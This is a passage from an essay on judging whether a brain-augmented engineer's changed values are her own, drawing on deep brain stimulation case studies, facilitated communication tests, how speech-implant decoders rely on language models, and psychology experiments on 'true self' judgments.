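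*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who had brain stimulation for severe Tourette's syndrome and said that she preferred her new, more "normal" self. Her family worried because her political and religious views had changed. She might have reconsidered those views once her symptoms no longer dominated her life, or the current might have altered them. We can't tell which from her satisfaction or her family's concern.

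By contrast, 19 of 29 Parkinson's patients in a study by Schüpbach and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues discuss, felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. The difference may partly reflect what the patients wanted, since people with OCD have the operation to think and feel differently, whereas people with Parkinson's mainly want to move better. Some of the strangeness may also have come from living in a body that suddenly worked. But the disease alone doesn't determine how people feel. Parkinson's patients in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* said they had become more themselves. One happily called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person.

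People can also feel that a device has changed them when it only gives them information. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a woman with an implant that forecast her epileptic seizures said "it became me" and "with this device I found myself". The forecasts had made her more confident because she could make plans without worrying about what might happen. Another patient in the same trial had the opposite experience. So if the engineer says the implant made her a new person, she may be describing what it allowed her to do rather than a change in her values.

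### Ratings before and after surgery

Most interviewers meet patients only after the operation, when patients have to remember what they used to be like. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients at the Cleveland Clinic, before surgery, to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose things like humour, optimism or friendliness. Before surgery, and again six and twelve months after it, each patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, separately rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics. 49 pairs completed all the ratings.

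Patients' and partners' average ratings both rose. Over the first six months, 27 patients reported a large change (at least one standard deviation) in one or more of their characteristics. Of these patients, 23 reported a total of 38 large increases, and the other four reported five large decreases. Partners reported 37 large increases and five large decreases.

Random noise would produce about as many decreases as increases, so something pushed the ratings up. It may not have been the stimulation, because there was no control group and people may rate themselves low in the anxious weeks before brain surgery. Merner and colleagues think the wish to justify the operation is an unlikely explanation, because they asked again only after six months and a year. But that wish can last much longer than a year. The increase in ratings wasn't related to how much better patients could move, which counts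 against the simplest version of the idea that they were just pleased with the result.

The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well overall. Patients whose ratings rose faster tended to have partners whose ratings rose faster too, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.66 for the named characteristics. Patients and partners agreed less about losses. Each group reported five, but when the researchers sorted them by type, only three could have been the same in both groups. For example, one patient reported a decline in a virtue such as integrity or tolerance, and no partner did.

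The method is well suited to finding out whether people lose what they already care about. It could miss a new trait, because a patient might become reckless while remaining as funny, friendly and optimistic as before.

### Relatives as witnesses

Other studies found that relatives noticed changes that patients didn't. De Haan and colleagues describe two, both on Parkinson's disease. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients and their caregivers, and the caregivers were about twice as likely as the patients to say that the patient had changed. Pham and colleagues gave 40 patients personality questionnaires before surgery and three months after. Relatives rated the patients as more impulsive after surgery, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged.

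| Study | What patients reported | What relatives reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 6 of 27 (22%) said they had changed | 10 (43.5%) said the patient had changed |
| Pham and colleagues | No change in acting without thinking | An increase in acting without thinking |
| *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* | No complaints from either patient | Harmful behaviour in both patients |
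| Merner and colleagues | Large losses of valued traits in 4 of 49 | Large losses in 4 of 49 |

Part of the gap in the first row may come from the question. Lewis and colleagues asked whether the patient's personality had changed, and allowed only a yes or a no. De Haan and colleagues point out that someone who feels more like herself may well say no. Her husband might say yes about the same behaviour. This can't explain the gap in the second row, where both groups rated a particular habit.

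Relatives have an advantage as witnesses because the stimulation doesn't act on their brains. They may also notice a change sooner. Minutes after Adrian's stimulation began, someone asked whether he realised how completely he had changed, and he hadn't until he thought about it. Many of the OCD patients noticed that they were spending less time on their compulsions only after a therapist or someone else told them.

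But relatives have to live with the result. Adrian lost about 95% of his compulsions, and his favourite music changed from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He enjoyed dinners with friends and thought he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt that he was "not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops, went on at length about brain research and didn't notice when he was annoying people, so she was embarrassed to go out with him. They tried other settings on the implant, but his compulsions came back at once.

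Neither he nor his wife could settle who he really was. Stimulation may have made him less sensitive to other people's reactions, and so a poor judge of his own behaviour. His wife was describing a real loss, but the man she married had OCD, and some of what she missed may have been the illness. The care partners in Merner and colleagues' study were better placed to judge, since they had known the patients for an average of 34 years and the patients had been diagnosed only about nine years before.

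It would help to separate what a relative has seen from what she concludes. Adrian's wife could probably be trusted when she said that he talked to strangers. Whether this made him less himself was a matter of judgement, and her embarrassment gave her a stake in the answer. An examiner could likewise ask the engineer's husband how she reacts when someone overrules a colleague, and give that answer more weight than his opinion of whether she is still the same woman.

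A relative can also be biased in the other direction. A son who spent years caring for his father, for example, may badly want the treatment to have worked. Shaw and colleagues report that families often grieve for familiar traits while patients feel liberated. If patient and relative agree despite having different interests, that is stronger evidence than either account alone. If they disagree, the examiner has reason to look further, but not to assume that the relative is right.

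### How common is personality change?

Gilbert and colleagues argued that philosophers had written a great deal about brain stimulation changing people's personalities, based on very little evidence. According to a reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, Gilbert's team found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant support for a link. None of the eight studies that had investigated such changes had a control group. Patients might seem different because they found it hard to adjust to recovery, or because problems that the disease had masked were now visible.

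Recovery isn't the only other explanation. The OCD patients whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed had also received psychotherapy, and hope and close attention from specialists may change people too. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial of stimulation for depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved with the current on and 2 of 14 with it off. (Another trial did find a benefit from the current.)

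Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues accept that personality changes seem fairly rare, and that philosophers have given them more attention than their frequency warrants. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?*, which defends the identity debate, also says that in many cases nobody notices any effect. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the controlled trials that Gilbert and colleagues want could show what causes the changes.

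Switching a patient's stimulator on and off can help show whether a personality change comes directly from the stimulation or from her recovery. If her personality changes while the stimulator is on but her symptoms don't improve, recovery can't be the cause. If her symptoms improve but her personality stays the same, recovery evidently doesn't have to change people. But the two changes often happen together, and if both disappear when the current stops, either explanation still fits. To separate them, researchers would need a control group that had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such people would be very hard to find, because doctors often use stimulation only when everything else has failed.

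Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues think the cause of a change matters less than it seems, because a disturbing change deserves attention whatever caused it. That is reasonable in a clinic, but the engineer's examiner mainly wants to know the cause.

These cases do suggest one experiment that could help the engineer's examiner. Newer electrodes can steer the current, so researchers can vary which tissue it reaches and see whether the benefit and the personality change rise and fall together. The project could try this with the engineer, measuring her reasoning with problems that have known answers. If one setting left her reasoning just as good but brought back both her old discomfort and her old view about the city's vote, better reasoning alone wouldn't explain the new view. If no setting separated her improved reasoning from these changes, as with Adrian's recovery and his new behaviour, the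 examiner would have learned little.

The published discussion is much larger than the evidence behind it. Shaw and colleagues searched for work from 2014 to 2024 on the ethics of brain stimulation and related techniques for psychiatric and neurological conditions, and included 77 publications. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other texts and opinions, 10 were interview studies, and 2 contained quantitative data. A search for papers on ethics will miss clinical studies that never mention it, so more data exist than these counts include. Still, when many papers discuss the same few patients, such as the Dutch man with mania, readers can overestimate how many patients the evidence comes from.

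### From patients to the engineer

These figures don't measure how likely an augmentation is to change someone's values. Surgeons chose the electrode sites to relieve particular symptoms, and an implant meant to improve reasoning would probably act on other circuits and change them more. The individual cases are more useful, because a single case can show that something is possible. The two patients with hypomania show that someone can be unaware of a change that her family sees clearly, and the 70-year-old's case suggests that someone can also notice a change and reject it.

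The patients were also ill, so they could readily explain feeling more like themselves by saying that the treatment had removed something that was in the way. The engineer has no illness to remove, so if she says that the implant revealed who she really was, an examiner should ask which earlier self she means and look for signs of it in what she wrote and did before the operation. Unlike Adrian, she would have a recent healthy self to compare with. But like a patient who fears that her symptoms will return, she has a reason to speak well of the device, because she would lose her new abilities without it.

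The implants didn't make these patients smarter, so the studies can't show how well relatives would judge someone whose implant did. The engineer's husband might find her strange only because he could no longer follow her conversation. Relatives would be most useful for judging things that don't require following her arguments, such as whether she still keeps promises that have become inconvenient.

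The project could also borrow Merner and colleagues' design. Before the operation, the engineer would name the values she would most hate to lose, and she and several people close to her would rate how strongly she showed them. They would also rate some traits that nobody expected to change, in case she acquired a new trait. The witnesses should include people who would gain nothing from the project's success. De Haan and colleagues say that in a clinic, the therapist has to weigh the patient's account against the family's. An examiner who did this while working for the project would also have an interest in the answer.

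## Whether a communication device speaks for its user

The interviews with brain-implant patients rest on the assumption that the words came from the patient. If the engineer's implant also turns her brain signals into text, her examiner can't assume this, because the software may have garbled the sentence about welfare, or someone or something else may have written it. Unlike a change in her values, this problem can be checked against a known answer, because the examiner can give her a message to send and see whether it arrives.

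### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication, which needed no electronics, is the best-studied failure of this kind. It began in the 1970s and 1980s, when Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Australia, supported the hands or arms of teenagers with cerebral palsy while they pointed at letters. Helpers in many countries then used the method with autistic people and people with severe intellectual disabilities. People who had never spoken seemed to type whole sentences.

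People have acted on messages that users typed with a helper. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a court that let a girl leave her institution and go to school after she typed that she wanted to. Some users typed accusations of sexual abuse. In one case from *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments on a website critical of the method, a father had to leave home for six months. Researchers then tested his son, who typed correct answers only when the helper knew them.

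In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test from the O.D. Heck Center in New York State, whose staff used facilitated communication and expected to show that it worked. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?* describes how twelve autistic users each sat beside one of nine helpers, with a screen arranged so that neither could see the other's picture. The user looked at a picture of an everyday object and had to type its name. In some trials the helper saw no picture, in others the same picture, and in others a different one. Across 180 trials, judges found no clear correct answer to a picture that only the user had seen. When the two pictures differed, the only correct names typed were for the helper's picture.

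Those last trials are the most informative because a user who was nervous or couldn't find the right word might type nothing or nonsense, but could not name a picture on the other side of the screen.

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested all 11 children who regularly used the method at school in a Finnish city, though some children didn't finish a few of the tasks. They tested the children in familiar rooms, accepted approximate answers, and asked helpers to close their eyes instead of blocking their view with a screen.

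| Task | What the helper knew | Answers that fitted what the child saw | Answers that included what the helper saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming familiar objects | The object | 83% | |
| Naming almost the same objects | Nothing | 2% | |
| Naming pictures | A different picture | 0 of 34 | 13 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 | 14 of 35 |
| Copying words | The same words | 18 of 28 | |
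| Copying words | Different words | 2 of 72 | 35 of 72 |

Overall, 81 of 100 answers were right when the helper knew the answer, and 3 of 190 were right when the helper didn't. One boy could write his name with a pen, but typed "gåujy" when his helper's eyes were shut. In an earlier session he had apparently explained, with no spelling mistakes, that he used the method only with certain people to be sure of being understood. When the researcher quietly turned the keyboards face down, two children turned theirs back over and the others kept tapping the blank surface.

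The helpers weren't lying, and those at the O.D. Heck Center were devastated by the results. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow reproduced the illusion that the answers come from the other person. Each of 19 students rested two fingers on keys marked yes and no, with a partner's fingers on top, and tried to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the researchers and heard no questions. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, and on average credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. Students who believed more strongly in facilitated communication credited the partner with more.

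Later reviews agree with the early tests. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control", and Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues found nothing to change that conclusion in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. The Star's *The assisted spelling technique* (2026) reports that some people still promote assisted spelling. Ralf Schlosser, an expert on assisted communication, told The Transmitter that advocates of such methods have to show who is writing the messages.

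*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* offers some evidence on the other side. It found that texts typed this way usually carry linguistic traces of both the user and the helper. The user may therefore play some part in the writing, although a helper might also write in a different voice for each child. The researchers add that their method can't show which of the two supplied the content. So a sentence can sound like the engineer and still say something she didn't mean.

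### How a speech implant fills in the gaps

Speech implants also have a language model as an intermediary. This is software that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow one another.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. He used his implant for more than 3,800 hours, mostly at home without researchers. While he tries to talk, 256 electrodes record from the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for likely sequences that fit those sounds. Once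 he finishes, a larger language model rescores the best candidates, and the highest-scoring one appears on his screen.

The language model helps because the brain signals are often ambiguous and most wrong guesses don't make sense. But it can also override a correct signal. Suppose the engineer tries to say "Officials can't overrule the vote", and her signals favour "can't" over "can" by 3 to 2, but the language model rates "can" as five times as likely. Multiplying the odds gives 10 to 3 in favour of "can", so she appears to have said the opposite of what she meant. The weaker the signal, the more the choice depends on what people usually write. Someone with an unusual opinion will therefore face more of these errors, and ten colleagues whose implants run the same language model will have errors in the same direction.

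Accuracy has improved quickly. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported that 23.8% of words were wrong with a large vocabulary. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier study of the man with ALS, reported an error rate of 2.5%, and Card and colleagues later reported 0.8%.

The 99.2% accuracy comes from sessions where he tried to say sentences aloud from a screen. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less, accuracy was 96.5%. If errors were independent, a 25-word statement would have no errors 82% of the time at the higher rate and 41% at the lower one. In daily life, he rated 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. He judged strictly and often ran several sentences together, so these figures don't mean that people usually misunderstood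 him.

Other people wouldn't notice many of the errors. The user marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, but a reader can't tell that any word is wrong, let alone which one. He rated another sentence, about somebody creating a video game for killer whales, as mostly correct. The system can also read his sentences aloud in a synthetic copy of the voice he had before his illness, so his family may hear a mistake in his own voice.

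Other decoders leave even more to the software. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, point out that a text output can be an exact transcription, a choice from a list of candidates or a reconstruction of the general meaning. With a reconstruction, the engineer might have meant roughly what the screen shows without having chosen any of the words. That would be good enough for ordering lunch, but it could easily lose the difference between "welfare matters" and "welfare comes first".

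### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Users sometimes deliberately have software write part of what they say. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink brain implant. He announced on the social network X that he was typing with his brain, and he invited questions. According to CAFE, readers noticed how polished his replies were, and he confirmed that the chatbot Grok had helped write them. He had asked it to turn his text into full answers. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

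Smith's claim seems fair. Politicians take responsibility for speeches that other people write, and Smith, unlike most of the children in Finland, can type without a helper and object to a bad draft. CAFE's commentary warns more broadly that people may one day need legal protection for their thoughts as well as their speech. Researchers have made a similar demand about assisted typing. Stephen Camarata, for example, argues that autistic people who use communication aids have a right to have their authorship protected.

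An examiner needs more than Smith's kind of responsibility. If the engineer typed "welfare matters more" and a chatbot expanded it into three paragraphs, she might approve all three because they read well. Writing assistants that favor one view can also shift what their users think. The project should keep her original words, her instructions to the chatbot and the finished text, but treat only her original words as her report.

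### Checks on the channel

The picture test also works for implants as long as the intermediary can't guess the answer. In the Finnish pilot sessions, all the children who used the method typed their mother's name correctly and none could type their own birthday. The researchers hadn't checked what the helpers knew, so the correct names didn't show that the children were writing. A language model with access to the engineer's emails could also produce her mother's name, so a picture drawn that morning would be a better test.

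Copying sentences is a picture test too, provided the software doesn't receive the sentences. The examiner could make the test more relevant by having her copy 100 sentences in favour of residents' control and 100 in favour of welfare. Suppose 6 of the first set come out as support for welfare, and 1 of the second as support for control. The device is then biased towards welfare, but a pro-welfare sentence on the screen is still fairly strong evidence of her view, because it would be about 16 times as likely if she meant it as if she meant the opposite (0.99 / 0.06). She could strengthen this evidence by saying the same thing in several different ways.

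Another check is to have the user confirm each sentence, ideally by a method that doesn't use the decoder. The man in Card and colleagues' study could select on-screen buttons with his eyes to correct and rate what the decoder had written. At the O.D. Heck Center, by contrast, the helpers asked the users whether they agreed to take part in the experiment, and all twelve typed yes with a helper's hand on theirs. The researchers sensibly asked parents, guardians or a committee for consent as well.

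People's confirmations are less reliable when they are tired or inattentive. In the choice-blindness experiments, volunteers accepted about half of the altered records of their opinions. Accepting a wrong sentence could also have lasting effects on the device, because Card and colleagues trained their decoder partly on sentences that the man had confirmed as correct.

The examiner can also remove the intermediary. One experiment in *Controlled Studies* replaced the human helper with a mechanical hand support. All six users had scored above chance with a person holding their hand, but none could type with the mechanical support. The equivalent for an implant is to run the decoder without the language model. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, did this with recordings from a person with ALS and got 23.8% of characters wrong, often because the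 decoder put the gaps between words in the wrong place. If character errors were independent, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be entirely correct (0.762⁵ ≈ 0.26).

Repeating every sentence would be too tedious for conversation, but it would work for checking one important word. If the raw signal distinguishes "can" from "can't" 75% of the time, and the engineer repeats the sentence nine times, the majority result will be right about 95% of the time, unless a faulty electrode causes the same mistake on every attempt. The examiner should also feed the system signals recorded while the user was resting. If the system still produces fluent opinions about welfare, they aren't the user's.

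### Her message, but perhaps not her old values

If the engineer passes all of these checks, the examiner knows that she was trying to say that welfare comes first. But if an implant had dulled her discomfort a year ago, she would be trying to say the same thing, and a perfect decoder would transmit it accurately. The picture test works because the experimenter chose the picture and can compare the user's answer with it. The examiner has no independent knowledge of the engineer's original preference to compare her answer with.

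A message can also express a person's authentic values even if someone else wrote it. For example, Smith might read a draft by Grok and find that it states what he has always believed better than he could.

Knowing where the processing happened is not enough to settle both questions. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that any processing which directly determines whether someone's consent is valid must take place in that person's own brain. This is a reasonable rule for stopping a chatbot from signing a contract on its user's behalf. It doesn't help with the engineer, because the feeling that the implant dulled was in her own brain, and so was all the reasoning that followed.

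The checks on the channel also assume that she has finished forming the thought before the device transmits it. That is roughly true of an implant that reads attempts to speak, but it would not be true of the kind of augmentation Tim Urban imagined, in which an AI supplies an answer and the user feels that they thought of it. Removing the software would then change both what she was trying to say and how accurately it came out, so the examiner could not tell from the difference what the device had added.

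## Surveys and experiments on outside judges

By now the examiner may have the engineer's old letters, her answers with the implant off, her husband's account and a log from the device. A project would probably appoint a panel to weigh this evidence and decide whether her new view about welfare is her own. Psychologists have studied how people make this kind of judgement, and many of their findings raise problems for panels.

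### How people judge a "true self"

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave people short stories about someone who changes. In one, Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Other participants read the same story in reverse. Everyone chose whether the change came from Omar's "true self" (the deepest and most essential part of him), from a "surface self" picked up from society, or from neither. People chose the true self more often when the change was for the better.

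Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans. Participants credited the true self with 68% of changes for the better, 54% of changes for the worse, and a little over a third of changes with no moral content, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. In one story the result was reversed, with 59% crediting the true self when a boss changed for the worse and 44% when the boss changed for the better. But when participants rated how true the person was now being to themselves, the ratings were higher after changes for the better in all eight moral stories.

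De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues ran the same test in four countries for *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*. The table gives effect sizes for the rating question as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings explained by the moral direction of the change, after setting aside other measured differences. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large.

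| Study | People analysed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues | 130 | 0.33 |
| Lee and Feldman | 803 | 0.22 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, United States | 119 | 0.49 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, Colombia | 204 | 0.32 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, Singapore | 102 | 0.39 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, Russia | 126 | 0.40 |

The participants outside the United States came from universities, so they may not be typical of their countries. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* also points out that people in many cultures could see morality as central to the self without distinguishing a true self from an ordinary one.

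A low opinion of human nature doesn't seem to remove the bias towards seeing good changes as truer to a person than bad ones. The pattern might be a reasonable inference, because if most people are decent, good behaviour probably does reveal more about them than bad behaviour. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues measured how misanthropic 262 Americans were. The more misanthropic ones were more inclined to expect a reformed person to relapse. Yet even the most misanthropic thought that people who had improved were being truer to themselves than people who had got worse (5.9 against 4.1 on a nine-point scale).

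Judges also disagree about which changes are improvements. Lee and Feldman included eight political changes, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality or an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated, again out of nine, how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging.

| Judges | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
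| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |

Both camps read the same stories, so the difference must come from the readers. Its effect size was 0.35, compared with 0.04 among 201 people in the original experiment. The increase may be partly because American politics became more polarised in the years between.

A panel could therefore call the engineer's new view authentic because its members like it. Judges who put welfare first would tend to conclude that she had finally understood herself, while judges who prize control would tend to blame the implant. De Haan and colleagues, who worked with brain-implant patients, warn that coming closer to your ideal self isn't the same as becoming more yourself. A panel that confused the two would make a worse mistake, because it would be judging her by its own ideal rather than hers.

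A judge's agreement with the new view is relevant because, if welfare does matter more than control, better reasoning is more likely to have led the engineer to that conclusion. A judge who thinks the engineer is right therefore has some reason to think she reasoned her way there. But this reason is only as strong as the judge's own grounds for the moral claim, and a judge who already knew the answer would have little need for the engineer's advice.

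The engineer's endorsement of her new view may also sway the panel. In an experiment that *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports, more than 600 people read about Jim, who became a better or a worse person and either did or didn't endorse the change. They rated his identity as slightly less changed when he endorsed it (75.8 against 79.7, where individual answers typically varied by about 17). When he endorsed the change, their ratings didn't depend on whether he had become better or worse. If panels behave the same way, their moral opinions may matter less in the engineer's case, because she endorses her new view. But the implant could have produced the endorsement they would be relying on.

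### Relatives of people with brain disease

People's judgments of strangers in stories are weak evidence of how a husband or an old friend would judge. Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* describes a 2015 study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols. They recruited 248 people who had a relative with Alzheimer's disease, ALS or frontotemporal dementia, which often alters behaviour before it affects memory. The researchers measured how much the patient seemed to have become a different person. They analysed the results with structural equation models, which estimate how much each of several connected factors contributes to a result. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Moral Traits, Not Memory, Considered Core Component of Our Identity*, damage to the patient's moral faculties played the main part in this perceived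 change.

Strohminger commented that a person may change a lot without seeming to become someone else, but that damage to their moral faculties can make them unrecognisable. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* reports that Strohminger and a colleague had found a similar pattern in an earlier online survey about imaginary cases, including a brain transplant.

This is partly good news for the project, since the examiner most wants relatives to notice a change in values. But the examiner can learn little else from hearing that "she's still the same person." The engineer's family might say so even if the implant had greatly altered her memory or her way of thinking. They might also say so if her values had shifted in a direction they admired. The patients' relatives were reacting to moral damage, whereas the engineer's husband may see only that she now talks more about saving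 lives. The study also measured how patients seemed to their families. Nobody had a ground truth for whether a patient had really become someone else, and neither did the wife of the man with the OCD implant.

### What judges make of agreement

The panel will also hear that nine colleagues with the same implant agree with the engineer. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) studied what people infer from agreement when they know nothing else about those who agree.

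The research began with simulations in which each person guessed a number. Less competent people's guesses were scattered more widely around the right answer. Groups whose guesses lay close together were usually nearer the truth. They also tended to contain more competent people, though the strength of this link varied a lot with how competence was spread through the population. The simulations assumed that people guessed independently and that nothing pushed all the guesses the same way. An implant that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction breaks the second assumption.

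Pfänder and colleagues then ran six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK. In the first, participants saw the guesses of three or ten strangers playing an unspecified game. When the guesses were close together, participants were more confident about the right answer (4.6 against 3.2) and rated the players as more competent (4.8 against 3.5), both on seven-point scales. Experiments with multiple-choice answers gave similar results.

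Some of the experiments tested whether people discount agreement when something other than accuracy could explain it. In one, participants were slightly *more* confident when they learned that the players had discussed the game at length before guessing than when the players had guessed separately. That may be sensible, because groups often do better when they talk. In another, three experts predicted a share price. Some participants learned that all three had invested in the share and would gain if other people believed in roughly the price they predicted. Their agreement should then have been nearly worthless as evidence, but it still raised participants' ratings of the experts' accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for experts with no stake. When financial advisers recommended one of three investments, a shared stake reduced the effect of agreement by only about a quarter.

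People seem to worry less about informants who share a source of information than about informants who share a motive. In *Social influence and informational independence*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy asked 200 Americans to predict mayoral elections in fictional towns. After a first guess, each participant saw five cartoon townspeople who disagreed with them. Sometimes the five watched four different television channels, and sometimes four of them watched the same one. Participants shifted their predictions towards the townspeople's by almost exactly the same amount in both cases.

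Earlier results had conflicted. Mercier and Miton found that people gave less weight to three friends' opinions of a restaurant when all three had heard about it from Peter. Yousif and colleagues found no such effect when several newspapers quoted the same economist. Sulik and colleagues suggest that the friends who mentioned Peter may have sounded as if they were passing on hearsay, while the others seemed to have eaten at the restaurant. If so, people may have given the friends' opinions less weight because they were hearsay, not because they shared a source.

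People do see the value of independence when someone asks them about it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, had 465 people play a fire investigator. An expert called Eric reported arson. Participants could then ask for a report from Robert, who had read Eric's, or from Jimmy, who hadn't. They mostly preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence. But when they read the reports, Robert's changed their minds about as much as Jimmy's did. Whether the experts worked for the same company mattered least of all. (Everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having seen Robert's when judging Jimmy's, which may have blurred the difference.)

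An implant that ten colleagues share is more like a common employer or television channel than a common investment. So a panel that hears only that they have the same device may hardly discount their agreement. It might discount more if told that the device could push every answer towards welfare, since that sounds like the experts' stake in the share price, but probably still not enough. The project would do better to estimate a range for the number of independent reports the ten are worth, and tell the panel to count them as, say, one to five.

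### Choosing and briefing the judges

One remedy for judges who follow their own values is to appoint a panel whose members' values conflict. Lee and Feldman's figures suggest that a panel split evenly between liberals and conservatives would give an average rating of 5.84 to changes towards liberal values and 5.76 to changes towards conservative ones. The gap between the two ratings would be less than a tenth of a point, compared with more than a point within each camp. But Lee and Feldman questioned people one at a time, so their results don't show what would happen if the two camps argued with each other.

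For the engineer, the judges should differ about control and welfare, which may have little to do with how they vote in elections. The project should count each camp separately. If all five judges who favour welfare call her view authentic and all five who favour control call it a side effect, the verdicts reflect only the judges' own values. If four of the five who favour control accept the view as hers, their verdict is stronger evidence because they dislike the view. A mixed panel can't help when everyone likes the same thing. If the implant had made her more generous, for example, both camps and even the misanthropes would probably approve.

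The project could also show judges both reports without saying which came before the operation, and ask which fits better with her letters and past decisions. This would stop them from favouring the later report because they expect the implant to have improved her, or the earlier one because they distrust implants. Someone would first have to rewrite both reports in equally plain language, since judges could otherwise guess that the cleverer one came after the operation.

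Hiding which view came first wouldn't stop judges from picking the one they prefer. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with men. He has the belief and the desire at the same time, so the story has no before and after. Liberals tended to say that the desire came from his true self, while conservatives tended to say that the belief did.

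The reversed stories in these experiments suggest a better check. The project could show half of a large group of outside judges the engineer's real case, and the other half a reversed version in which she moves from putting welfare first to putting control first, with equally good evidence about how the change came about. If 70% call the real change her own but only 40% say the same of the reversed one, much of the 70% reflects the judges' own views of welfare. The reversed version would be hard to write, because the mortality figures that favour welfare would need an equally persuasive counterpart that favours control.

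Finally, the project can set its criteria before the operation, when nobody knows how the engineer will change. For example, it might decide that her concern for control has survived if, in at least four of five staged situations, she still gives up something she wants so that other people can decide for themselves. Judges then couldn't choose a standard afterward to get the verdict they want, although they could still have chosen a poor one beforehand.

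Scientists already use some of these precautions on themselves. Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) accepted Lee and Feldman's plan before they had collected any data. De Freitas and colleagues removed the names of countries before coders classified how participants had described themselves, and the coders agreed well with one another. These examples show that the precautions are practical, but neither team compared judges who took them with judges who didn't, so the results don't show how much bias the precautions would remove. A project could measure this by recording an unaugmented volunteer's preference, deliberately altering that preference, and then giving the same file on the volunteer to panels that work under different rules.
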